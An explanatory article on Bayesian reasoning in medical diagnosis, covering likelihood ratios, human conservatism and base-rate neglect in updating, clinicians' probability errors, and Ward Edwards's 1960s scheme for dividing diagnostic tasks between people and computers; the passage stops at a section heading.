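# Dividing diagnosis between doctors and machines, from the Bayesian aids of the 1960s to clinical AI

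## What does it mean to revise a diagnosis correctly?

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease explains a patient's symptoms. Researchers have built computer programs to help with it since around 1960. The early programs applied probability theory to hospital records. Current ones include AI systems that analyze X-rays and heart tracings, and language models that generate prose about a case. Software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient is called clinical decision support. In most settings, the clinician still makes the decision.

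In the 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, gave an unusually definite answer to the question of how doctors and programs should share the work. He proposed that people judge what each piece of evidence shows and that a computer combine their judgements, because people revise their opinions too little when they do the combining themselves. Assessing this proposal requires a standard for correct revision. Probability theory provides one, and applying it takes little more than multiplication.

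### The steps of a diagnosis

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain. The doctor has a list of diseases that might be causing it. Questions, an examination and perhaps a blood test produce findings. Each finding makes some diseases more likely and others less likely, and the doctor has to judge by how much. Those judgements then have to be combined into an overall opinion, which has to lead to an action, such as operating, waiting or sending the patient home.

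Doctors rarely work through these steps in order, and a surprising finding can send them back to the list. Separating the steps is still useful because each can go wrong in its own way. For example, if the true disease was never on the list, the diagnosis will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Ledley and Lusted brought this kind of analysis into medicine with *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, published in *Science* in 1959. Roughly, they used symbolic logic to narrow the list to the diseases that fit the findings, probability to rank those diseases, and value theory to weigh the possible treatments. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks the 1959 article as the most important in the field before 1960.

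### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest in odds. If 20 of every 100 patients like this one have appendicitis and the other 80 have non-specific abdominal pain (pain that settles without anyone finding a cause), the odds of appendicitis are 20 to 80, or 1:4. In general, a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The odds before a finding is known are called the prior odds, and the odds that take the finding into account are called the posterior odds.

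The strength of a finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under one diagnosis than under another. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, illustrate it with smoking and obstructive airway disease. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked for 40 "pack-years" or more (packs a day multiplied by years of smoking), compared with 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence for the disease. Almost 17% of both groups had smoked for 20 to 40 pack-years, so that finding has a ratio of about 1 and makes the disease neither more nor less likely.

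Medical papers more often report a test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Two divisions turn these into likelihood ratios:

positive result: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

negative result: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

If 40 pack-years counts as a positive test for airway disease, the sensitivity is 28.4% and the specificity 98.6%. The negative likelihood ratio is then 0.73, so a lighter smoking history is only weak evidence against the disease, even though a heavy one is strong evidence for it. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* applies the same calculation to AI readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. These give a positive ratio of 3.85 and a negative ratio of 0.26. If a patient's prior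 probability of disease was 20%, a positive reading would raise it to 49% and a negative one would lower it to 6%.

Those last figures come from Bayes's theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. For a disease A and a finding D, the theorem is:

P(A given D) = P(D given A) × P(A) ÷ P(D)

The awkward term is P(D), the frequency of the finding among all patients, whatever is wrong with them. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, wrote the theorem out once for each of two competing hypotheses and divided one line by the other. P(D) cancels, and what remains is the odds form:

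posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

This version requires only the ratio of a finding's frequencies in the diseases being compared, not the exact frequencies or how common the finding is overall. When there are several findings, the posterior odds after one become the prior odds for the next, and the order of the findings doesn't affect the result.

The prior odds matter a good deal, as medical students learn from the maxim that common things commonly occur. Spicer (1980), in *Test reduction*, examined records of acute abdominal pain from Northwick Park Hospital in London. Severe, worsening pain with guarding (tensing of the abdominal muscles when someone presses on them) occurred in 13.8% of the patients who turned out to need admission and in 1% of those who did not, a ratio of about 14. About 60% of the patients needed admission, so this pattern raises the probability of needing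 admission to 96%. In a population where only 10% needed admission, the same pattern would raise it to 61%.

### A worked example

Suppose the doctor finds three things in the patient whose odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain are 1:4. The pain has moved from the navel to the lower right of the abdomen, there is guarding, and the abdomen is rigid, meaning that the muscles stay hard even when no one is pressing. The frequencies below are invented.

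| Finding | Frequency in appendicitis | Frequency in non-specific pain | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:4 | 20% |
| Pain has moved | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3:4 | 43% |
| Guarding | 60% | 30% | 2 | 6:4 | 60% |
| Rigidity | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 15:4 | 79% |

The three ratios multiply to 15, and 15 × 1/4 gives odds of 15:4, so the findings together raise the probability of the diagnosis from 20% to 79%. No single finding would do this alone. Deeks and Altman call evidence strong only when the ratio is above 10 or below 0.1, and the largest ratio here is 3.

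A revision can be correct in this sense and still favor the wrong diagnosis. If the frequencies are accurate, about one in five patients with exactly these findings will not have appendicitis, and a doctor who reports a 79% probability of it has described the situation correctly.

### Evidence that adds up

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the statistician I. J. Good's wording, initial log-odds plus weight of evidence gives final log-odds, where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good compares it to the scales of the goddess of justice, with evidence for a hypothesis in one pan and evidence against it in the other.

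Good had learned the method from Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that the codebreakers kept score in a unit Turing called the deciban. The score in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so ratios of 2, 4 and 10 are worth about 3, 6 and 10 decibans. In the appendicitis example, the patient starts at −6 and the findings add about 5, 3 and 4. The total is +6, or odds of 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Rounding to whole numbers puts the result off by one percentage point.

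Good estimated that the smallest change in evidence a person can sense is about one deciban, which multiplies the odds by roughly 5/4. This would raise an even chance to about 56%. He expected the unit to eventually improve the judgements of doctors and lawyers.

The starting score depends on the choice of comparison group, which the scale does not determine. Good points out that a suspect's initial probability of guilt is tiny if the comparison group is everyone in the world, but much larger if it is the village where the crime took place. Doctors face the same choice with appendicitis, where the prior odds depend on whether the group is everyone with a sore abdomen, everyone who comes to hospital with one, or only those of the patient's age.

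### When two findings are really one

The calculation in the table relies on an unstated assumption that guarding and rigidity are conditionally independent. Their ratios can be multiplied only if, among patients with the same diagnosis, the presence of one sign doesn't change the probability of the other. Patients with appendicitis who guard must be just as likely to have a rigid abdomen as those who don't, and the same must be true among patients with non-specific pain.

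That is hard to believe of these two signs. Spicer remarks that some clinicians might not distinguish rigidity from guarding at all. If every patient with a rigid abdomen also guards, both signs occur together in 25% of appendicitis patients and 10% of the others, the same shares that have rigidity. Their joint ratio is then 2.5, not the 5 that multiplication gave. The correct calculation is 3 × 2.5 × 1/4, which gives odds of 7.5:4 and a probability of 65%.

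Multiplying the ratio of 2 for guarding by the ratio for rigidity among patients who guard gives the same answer. Among those patients, 25 of the 60 with appendicitis have a rigid abdomen, as do 10 of the 30 with non-specific pain. The ratio for rigidity is therefore 1.25, so it adds only a little to guarding.

A computer that multiplied all three original ratios would do the arithmetic correctly, but its answer of 79% would still be too high. The error grows with the number of overlapping findings. If a program treated ten descriptions of a single sign with a ratio of 2 as separate evidence, it would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise this patient's probability from 20% to above 99%, instead of the 33% that the evidence justifies.

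Findings can be correlated without causing this trouble. In Edwards's Cold War example, Russia cancels all army furloughs and recalls its diplomats from the United States. The two events are likely to occur together because both are signs of a coming war. Given that war is coming, neither makes the other more likely, so each keeps its full weight. In his contrasting example, a murder suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. These two facts are linked by how left-handed people strike, and together they count for more than the product of their separate ratios. Ignoring dependence can therefore produce too little confidence as well as too much, though with symptoms that share one cause it usually produces too much.

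The overlap can also differ between diseases. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* uses the example of a painful, swollen, red knee. In several kinds of arthritis, the three findings are aspects of one inflammation. A slipped disc in the lower back can also cause knee pain, but without the swelling or redness.

### Why programs multiplied anyway

Counting how often each complete pattern of findings occurs in each disease avoids assuming that the findings are independent, but it requires many patients. Spicer's three signs, with two states each, make only eight patterns. The published frequencies for patients who did not need admission correspond to 104 people, but the frequency for severe, worsening pain with guarding is based on only one of them. With a longer list of signs, counting every pattern becomes impossible. Spicer calculated that a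 "very moderate" set of attributes for acute abdominal pain could generate about 10^17 patterns, when the world's population was about four billion.

Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, reports that most researchers in medical AI had rejected Bayesian methods, partly because the pure method required an impossible number of statistics and the only way around this seemed to be "absurd" assumptions of independence. Many builders of diagnostic programs made those assumptions anyway. As late as 1991, Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, described the independence model as the basis of most current methods.

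The assumption that signs are independent often worked well. Bland (2015), in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, calls it most unlikely to hold but adds that some simple systems have worked quite well with it. Spicer explains that a program can have its probabilities wrong and still rank the diagnoses correctly. For moderate, worsening pain with guarding, the Northwick Park records give a 91% probability of needing admission. Treating the signs as independent gives 94%, which leads to the same decision.

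When the choice of action depends on how probable a diagnosis is, its probability must be accurate as well as its rank among the alternatives. Nunes de Alencar, Helseth and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, apply likelihood ratios to heart attacks in which a coronary artery is blocked. They set the threshold for examining the arteries by catheter at 10%, because the procedure carries little risk, and the threshold for clot-dissolving drugs at 75%, because the drugs can cause serious bleeding. In the appendicitis example, 79% and 65% both make appendicitis the leading diagnosis, but only 79% would meet a 75% threshold.

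Nunes de Alencar and colleagues describe a woman in her early forties with chest pain, whose starting probability of a blocked artery was 1.4%. Pain of a typical kind (likelihood ratio 1.9) that spread to both arms (2.6) raised it to 6.6%, and signs on the ECG (about 14) raised it to roughly 50%. Her artery was blocked. They concede that multiplying overlapping signs this way "almost certainly overestimates" the true probability, or less often underestimates it. They kept the method because each step is visible, which is a fair reason in a teaching paper but less so when diagnosing patients.

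### Who should do which step?

The multiplication plainly suits a machine. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* describes it as difficult to imagine a physician carrying out a multi-stage Bayesian calculation, though it recommends likelihood ratios as a simpler route. A computer can work out these ratios where good records exist, by counting how often a sign occurs in each disease. Where they do not, someone with experience has to estimate how often it occurs, and someone also has to notice that guarding and rigidity are nearly the same thing. Edwards expected this work to fall mostly to human judgement, and drew up a table assigning each task in a decision to people, machines or both. Whether the doctor who has judged the findings should also combine them, or leave that step to a computer, depends largely on how well people combine evidence without help.

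## Do people, and doctors in particular, revise their opinions too little?

Psychologists in the 1960s mostly studied this question with poker chips. In the standard task, the experimenter describes two bags, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with 30% red and 70% blue. A coin toss decides which bag to use. The experimenter draws chips from it one at a time, putting each one back, and the subject estimates the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. The coin toss sets the prior odds at 1:1, the mix of colors fixes the likelihood ratio of every chip, and putting the chips back keeps the draws conditionally independent. The experimenter can therefore calculate the correct probability exactly, which a doctor can rarely do.

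One of Edwards's examples has six draws, five blue and one red. The red chip cancels one blue chip, leaving four. Each of the four multiplies the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 3/7, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.03. A subject who answers 0.45 has moved in the right direction, but only slightly. Edwards called this conservatism, meaning a smaller revision than Bayes's theorem requires. Economists call it underinference.

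### The size of the shortfall

A single number can express how conservative someone is. It is the weight, c, that the person gives to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

A weight of 1 is correct, and anything lower is conservative. The subject who answered 0.45 has a weight of about 0.06. In the appendicitis example, the three findings had a combined ratio of 15 and raised the probability from 20% to 79%. With a weight of 0.5, the ratio becomes the square root of 15, about 3.9, and the probability rises only to 49%.

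Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments to find out what affects the weight people give to evidence. Most subjects were conservative, meaning that they revised their opinions less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Changing the prior probabilities or showing more chips as evidence did not affect how conservative they were, but they were less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence.

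Edwards gives the weights for twelve of these subjects, who answered in odds on a logarithmic scale. The weight was 0.32 for bags with an 85:15 mix of colors, 0.52 for a 70:30 mix and 1.42 for a 55:45 mix. With the weakest evidence, then, subjects revised too much. Converting the weights back into likelihood ratios shows how little the subjects distinguished between the bags:

| Mix of colors | True likelihood ratio of one chip | Ratio the subjects acted on |
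|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 70:30 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 85:15 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The answers also depended on how the experimenters asked for estimates and paid for them. Subjects came closest to Bayes's theorem when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. Paying them for accuracy increased learning and reduced the differences between people. Paying in direct proportion to the probability a subject had given to the true bag brought the estimates nearest to correct overall, but with considerable overestimation. The overestimation is unsurprising, because a subject paid this way earns most by claiming certainty about whichever bag looks more likely.

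In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (1966), Phillips, Hays and Edwards moved to a harder task. Subjects watched dots appear on what the experimenters described as a computerized radar display with twelve sectors. Any of four states of the world could be producing the dots. Displays showed the prior probability of each state and how likely a dot was to fall in each sector under each state, so subjects had every number they needed. Their estimates were nearly correct after one dot but too cautious by the end of a sequence.

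Edwards summed up this research in a 1968 essay, *Conservatism in human information processing*. He wrote that, as a first approximation, it takes two to five observations to change a subject's opinion as much as one observation should, which corresponds to weights between 1/2 and 1/5. A doctor who revised opinions this little would order several tests to reach a conclusion that the first one already justified.

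### Misreading, bad combining or reluctance

Researchers proposed three explanations. People might misread each piece of evidence, treating a chip as weaker evidence than it is. They might read each piece correctly but combine the pieces badly. Or they might reach the right opinion but hesitate to report it because odds of 500:1 sound reckless.

The case for Edwards's proposal depends on which of these explanations is true, because having a computer do the multiplication directly fixes only errors in combining the evidence. If people misread the evidence, a computer that multiplies their likelihood ratios will give an answer as cautious as their own. If they avoid extreme answers, the fault is in the number they report, and a better way of asking might correct it.

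The case for misreading rests on what people believe about samples. Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards (1968) asked 24 students how often various samples, such as six red chips in eight draws, would come from each bag. The students thought unusual samples were more common than they are. Applying Bayes's theorem to these mistaken frequencies closely reproduced most of the students' cautious answers, as if they had misread the evidence but combined it correctly. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reports Edwards's objection that a sample of eight chips already combines eight pieces of evidence, so a student who misjudges it may have combined those pieces badly.

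Lawrence Phillips avoided this problem in his doctoral experiment, which Edwards includes in his report. His subjects were six editors of Michigan's student newspaper. A computer had counted how often 30 pairs of letters began or ended words in each editor's editorials. "TH", for example, was about twelve times as common at the beginning of a word as at the end. The editors first estimated this ratio for each pair. Phillips then showed them sequences of ten pairs, each sequence drawn from either a bag of word beginnings or a bag of word endings, and after each draw they gave odds on which bag it was. He could compare the correct odds, the odds calculated from the editors' estimated ratios using Bayes's theorem, and the odds the editors gave.

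The editors' own odds were far too cautious, at about one-twentieth of the correct odds for the bag of beginnings and less than one-thousandth for the bag of endings. In their estimated ratios, five of the six editors understated how strongly the pairs favored one bag over the other, and all six were biased toward beginnings. After Phillips corrected for this bias, the odds calculated from their ratios fell between the correct odds and the editors' own, so the editors had both misjudged the evidence and combined it badly. When combining the pairs, they gave most of them almost no weight and reacted mainly to a few striking ones, such as "TH".

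The bias toward beginnings shows a risk of using a computer to combine judgments. Before Phillips corrected for the bias, one set of calculated odds favored the wrong bag and another was more extreme than the correct odds, because the computer had multiplied the same small error ten times.

Du Charme tested the third explanation, reluctance to give extreme answers, with 26 students. They saw heights drawn from either American men, who averaged 68.2 inches, or American women, who averaged 63.0, and gave odds on which group they came from. Under Du Charme's assumptions, a height of 68.2 inches is about seven times as probable among men as among women, and two such heights together are about 48 times as probable. The students gave nearly correct odds up to about 10:1 in favor of either group, but were too cautious beyond that.

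The total strength of the evidence mattered more than the number of heights. A single height that was strong evidence made the students too cautious, but several weak ones together did not. Errors in combining evidence cannot easily explain this, because with a single height and prior odds of 1:1 there is nothing to combine. A simple reluctance to give large numbers doesn't fit perfectly either. When Du Charme set the prior odds at 10:1, the students revised almost correctly up to about 100:1. When the prior odds were 100:1, they did so up to nearly 1,000:1. They seem to have resisted moving more than about tenfold from wherever they started.

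Even on this explanation a machine could help, though less directly. The students responded less to a height once the odds were already high. Most single findings call for only moderate ratios, which people estimate fairly well, and a machine could multiply those separate estimates. Du Charme calculated that after six further findings the machine would reach odds about ten times those of a person keeping a running total. But it would be correcting the way the person reports an opinion, and the private opinion might already have been right.

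Edwards concluded that combining evidence badly was "a major, probably the major, cause of conservatism". Phillips's results support calling it a major cause better than they support calling it the major one. They show that people lose information when they combine pieces of evidence, but they come from six people who also misjudged the separate pieces.

### When people revise too much

From the 1970s, the best-known experiments on probability showed errors in the other direction. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. Some participants learned that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For the same description, the odds that the man was an engineer should be more than five times as high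 in the second case. The average answers were 50% and 55%, which differ in odds by a factor of only 1.2. This tendency to give too little weight to how common something is has become known as base-rate neglect.

Most of the chip experiments could not have revealed this error because they used prior odds of 1:1. The logarithm of those odds is zero, so someone who ignores the prior gives the same answer as someone who uses it correctly. When one diagnosis is much rarer than another, someone who ignores the prior can revise far too much, even if they underrate the evidence.

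In *Belief Bias Identification*, González-Fernández tested a range of proposed biases together in the laboratory and found that base-rate neglect persisted across the group as a whole, so it is not just a by-product of studying one bias at a time.

People can also overrate the evidence itself. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed that earlier single-draw experiments had used mixes of 60:40 or stronger. They recruited 500 people online and showed them single cards from one of two decks, with mixes from almost even to about 95:5. Participants treated very weak cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong cards as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overrating the cards to underrating them at a mix of about 64:36, a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

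On the curve they fitted, people would treat a finding with a ratio of 1.1 as if the ratio were almost 1.2, and one with a ratio of 20, like the heavy smoking history in airway disease, as if it were less than 8. These figures come from members of the public looking at cards, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how much doctors revise their opinions.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is. People therefore treat most evidence as moderately strong, and revise their opinions too much when it is weak and too little when it is strong. The weights from the 1966 chip experiments fit this account well, including the odd value of 1.42 for the weakest chips.

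A second experiment varied the prior probability as well as the strength of the card. Participants neglected base rates only slightly, giving the prior a weight of about 0.98, perhaps because they could see the prior directly as a choice among two, three or four decks. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket matters much more. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern.

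One result from the card experiments supports Edwards. People revised their opinions less after seeing several cards than after seeing a single card as strong as all of them together, whatever the total strength. They lost some information when combining the cards, apart from any error in judging a single card.

Kahneman and Tversky had found an extreme form of this in *Subjective Probability* (1972). Their subjects saw cards drawn from one of two decks. One deck had two cards of the first kind for every card of the second, and the other had the reverse. In every sample, two-thirds of the cards were of one kind. The correct probability that they came from the deck with more of that kind is 80% for 6 cards and above 99.99% for 60, but the median answers were 68% and 70%. The subjects judged by the proportion and almost entirely ignored the number of cards.

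*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) builds a more general theory on such neglect. In this theory, the strength of evidence depends on several features, and people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only for the features they notice. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to another feature and overreact to both. A doctor might similarly remember a test's sensitivity but neglect how often it is positive in healthy people. On this view, conservatism is one possible result of incomplete attention, and a change in the problem can reverse it.

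Training can reverse conservatism too. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) told people the correct answer after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when given a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, they revised too much, because they had learned to give more extreme answers without learning to weigh evidence better.

### What clinicians get wrong

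An early study of health workers fits Edwards's account. Schneider (1965), whose work Edwards describes, gave nurses signs and symptoms from patients recovering from surgery. The nurses judged how likely each finding was under each of two possible conditions, and then how probable each condition was. Multiplying their judgements of the individual findings gave considerably higher odds than the nurses' own estimates.

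That comparison shows that the two methods disagree, but not which is right, because Schneider had no independent measure of the correct answer. It is also valid only if the findings were conditionally independent. A nurse who recognized that two signs were aspects of the same problem would have been right to revise by less than the product.

Later studies gave doctors a problem with a known answer. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by physicians of clinical laboratory results*, questioned 60 people at Harvard teaching hospitals: 20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior physicians. They were told that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. If the test detects every case, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the posterior odds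 are 20:999, a probability of about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 answered 95%. The average answer was 56%.

For *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai and colleagues asked the same question of 61 people at a Boston-area hospital, most of them doctors. Fourteen were right, and 95% was again the most common answer.

Conservatism alone would have produced the opposite error. The table applies different weights to this problem and to the appendicitis example.

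| Weight on prior odds | Weight on evidence | Appendicitis (prior 20%, ratio 15) | Screening test (prior 0.1%, ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 79% | 2% |
| 1 | ½ | 49% | 0.4% |
| ½ | 1 | 88% | 39% |
| ½ | ½ | 66% | 12% |

Someone who gives half weight to everything, as in the last row, answers too low on the appendicitis problem and too high on the screening test. An answer that is too high or too low on one problem therefore reveals little about how a person weighs evidence in general.

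The most common answer to the screening problem is 95%. A doctor could arrive at it by ignoring the prior altogether, or by misunderstanding the false-positive rate and subtracting it from 100%, so we can't tell from the answers alone which mistake a doctor made.

*Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) described a similar problem about breast cancer. The prior probability of cancer was 1%, and the mammogram was positive in 79.2% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram was 7.7%. In an informal sample, about 95 of 100 doctors put it at around 75%. Ignoring the prior would have given 89%. The doctors' answer is closer to the test's sensitivity of 79.2%, which suggests that many had confused the probability of a positive test given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive test.

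The wording of such problems makes a large difference. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 doctors problems of this kind. The doctors solved about 10% of them when the numbers were probabilities and 46% when the same information was given as counts of people. In the screening problem, the counts would be 1 sick person with a positive test and about 50 healthy people with one, so the answer is roughly 1 in 51. Counts help because they already include the prior, so the doctor only has to divide. They help doctors combine the prior with the test result without a computer, although more than half of the answers were still wrong.

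These puzzles supply every number, so they test only whether doctors understand the numbers and can combine them. In practice, doctors must also know how common the disease is and how good the test is. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US practitioners, most of them doctors. The practitioners read descriptions of four clinical situations and estimated the probability of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The change in a person's estimate after a result implies a likelihood ratio, which the researchers compared with published evidence.

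| Test and condition | Ratio implied by estimates | Ratio in published evidence | Estimated probability after a positive result | Probability the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 4.8 | 2.6 | 95% | 46–65% |
| Mammogram, breast cancer | 44.3 | 13–33 | 50% | 3–9% |
| Exercise stress test, poor blood supply to the heart | 21 | 2–2.7 | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urine culture, urinary infection | 9 | 9 | 80% | 0–8.3% |

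The figures for practitioners are medians. For the urine culture, their implied ratio was exactly right, but their conclusion was badly wrong because their prior was far too high. They overestimated the prior in all four situations.

For the chest X-ray, practitioners overestimated both the prior probability of pneumonia and the likelihood ratio of a positive result. They put the prior at 80%, when the evidence supported 25–42%. If the true prior was one in three, a positive X-ray should raise the probability to about 57%. Correcting only the practitioners' likelihood ratio would still leave them at 91%, while correcting only their prior would bring them to 71%, so the prior was the larger error. For the stress test, their prior of 10% was also too high, but their likelihood ratio contributed more to the error, at 21 when it should have been less than 3.

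Practitioners sometimes revised too little after negative results. A negative mammogram has a likelihood ratio between 0.05 and 0.24, so it should sharply reduce the probability of cancer. The practitioners' estimates implied a median ratio of 1.0, so the typical practitioner did not revise at all. The same group revised too much after a positive mammogram.

The implied ratios come from estimates made before and after the test, so they mix what practitioners believe about the test with how they combine that belief with the prior. Phillips's experiment avoided mixing the two, but separating them here would require asking the same doctors for the likelihood ratio itself.

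In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (2015), Whiting and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that health professionals generally estimated the probability of disease after a test poorly, and tended to overestimate it after a positive result. "Conservative" is therefore wrong as a general description of doctors, who often revise inaccurately and usually overestimate the probability of an uncommon disease after a positive test.

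### Does the error have to be conservatism?

Edwards based his proposal on people's conservatism, but it requires only that they judge the separate pieces of evidence better than they combine them. A computer multiplies correctly whether the person it replaces would have ended up too high or too low. In the Harvard problem, a calculator given the three numbers returns 2%, but most of the doctors gave a different answer.

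The survey of practitioners shows how this can fail. A computer given their prior of 10% and their likelihood ratio of 21 for the stress test would return the same 70% they reached. To do better, it would need a more accurate prior or ratio, probably from patient records.

Edwards worried less about priors because he was designing for military intelligence, where reports arrive continuously. He expected them to "swamp" the starting probabilities so quickly that the designer could choose those almost arbitrarily. One positive screening test provides much less evidence, so in medicine the prior often needs as much care as the findings. Starting from 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000 changes the probability of disease after the test from 2% to 69%.

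When a machine multiplies likelihood ratios, errors in them partly cancel if some ratios are too high and others too low, but compound if they all lean the same way. One of Phillips's editors favored word beginnings by a factor of about 1.3 on each pair of letters, and over ten pairs that bias would multiply the odds by roughly 16. Overrating weak evidence has a similar effect. Ten independent findings, each with a true ratio of 1.1, should multiply the odds by 2.6, but if someone judges each one as the card players did, the computer will multiply them by 4.4.

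Conservatism may even offset the mistake of treating overlapping signs as independent. In the appendicitis example, guarding and rigidity overlapped, so the correct combined ratio was 7.5 rather than 15. A doctor who treated the signs as independent but gave them a weight of about 0.74 would correctly estimate 65%. A computer that removed the doctor's caution without accounting for the overlap would raise the estimate to 79%. The direction of human error therefore matters in practice, because correcting only one of two offsetting errors can make an estimate worse.

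Settling whether people's estimates of likelihood ratios are good enough for a computer to multiply together takes a trial; comparing people's judgments with Bayes's theorem can't do it. In such a trial, some people estimate the ratios for the computer, while others work out the final odds themselves from the same evidence. Edwards ran one, using an imaginary world on the brink of war.

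## How did Ward Edwards divide the work between people and computers?

Edwards developed his proposal for the US Air Force, whose command posts had sophisticated equipment for gathering and displaying information but still relied on showing it to the commander and letting him decide. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) traced this method back to Alexander the Great. A commander who revised his opinions as little as the students in the poker-chip experiments did would react too slowly, even with good radar.

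Edwards's alternative left the combining to a computer. He called it a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, and described it in full in his 1966 report to the Air Force, along with an experiment that compared it with three rival systems.

### Thirteen tasks

Edwards broke a decision into thirteen tasks and assigned each one to people, machines or both.

| Task | Who does it | When |
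|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognize that there is a decision to make | People | In advance |
| 2. List the possible actions | People | In advance |
| 3. List the states of the world that affect the outcome | People | In advance |
| 4. Identify what matters about the outcomes | People | In advance |
| 5. Judge each outcome on each of these points | People | In advance |
| 6. Combine those judgments into one payoff per outcome | Machines | In advance |
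| 7. Identify useful sources of information | People | In advance |
| 8. Collect the data | Both | As events unfold |
| 9. Filter, format and display the data | Both | As events unfold |
| 10. Estimate likelihood ratios | People | As events unfold |
| 11. Combine the ratios into posterior probabilities | Machines | As events unfold |
| 12. Choose the action with the highest expected value | Machines | As events unfold |
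| 13. Carry out the decision | Both | As events unfold |

Machines work alone on only three of the tasks, all of which consist of combining numbers. People work alone on seven, but they finish six of those before any evidence arrives. The seventh is estimating likelihood ratios after the evidence arrives. PIP can't add to people's list of possible explanations.

Task 12 gives the machine the choice of action as well as the diagnosis. For each action, it multiplies the payoff in each state of the world by the probability of that state and adds the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operating does 10 units of harm whether or not the patient has appendicitis, while waiting does 40 units if the patient has it and none otherwise. At a 65% probability of appendicitis, waiting has an expected harm of 26, compared with 10 for operating, so the machine would choose to operate. Edwards suspected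 that people should leave this step to a machine too, because in gambling experiments they favored bets at particular probabilities and overpaid for them. His own experiments covered only tasks 10 and 11.

### From the radar to the commander

Edwards illustrated the design with a simplified version of North American air defense. Radar and other sensors produce a stream of reports. Operators, or automatic equipment where it exists, discard the plainly irrelevant ones and put the rest into a standard format. Ideally they do this at the sensor, so useless data don't take up space on the communication lines.

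The reports then go to the likelihood ratio estimators, whom Edwards considered the heart of the system. They must be experts on the source of the report and on the hypotheses, and understand what a likelihood ratio is. With five hypotheses, four ratios per report are enough because the others follow by division, so 100 reports require 400 estimates. Edwards left open whether each expert should handle every report from one source or judge every report against one hypothesis.

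The computer multiplies the current odds by each new ratio and displays the result. The display might be a table of probabilities or, when locating a submarine, a map with an ellipse that has a 90% chance of containing it.

Edwards wanted people to estimate ratios only when there were no past cases to count. For example, no archive can show how often Russia launches 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days when it plans to attack within the hour. He thought counts were clearly better when they existed, and noted that they often do in medical diagnosis. By his reasoning, hospitals needed human estimates less than the Air Force did.

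The commander comes at the end of the chain. He is an experienced officer who knows the enemy's intentions, tactics and capabilities. If the calculated odds are patently absurd given what he knows, he can tell the computer so, which gives him a kind of veto. Edwards hoped he would seldom, if ever, use it.

Edwards also suggested treating the commander as one more source of evidence. The commander's opinion would then shift the calculated odds only as far as its strength as evidence justified, instead of overriding them as a veto would. A commander who used the veto whenever the display disagreed with his own impression would bring back the unaided judgment that PIP was supposed to replace. Edwards's experiments can't show how likely this is, because each system in them consisted of one person and had no commander.

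### Why people estimate ratios

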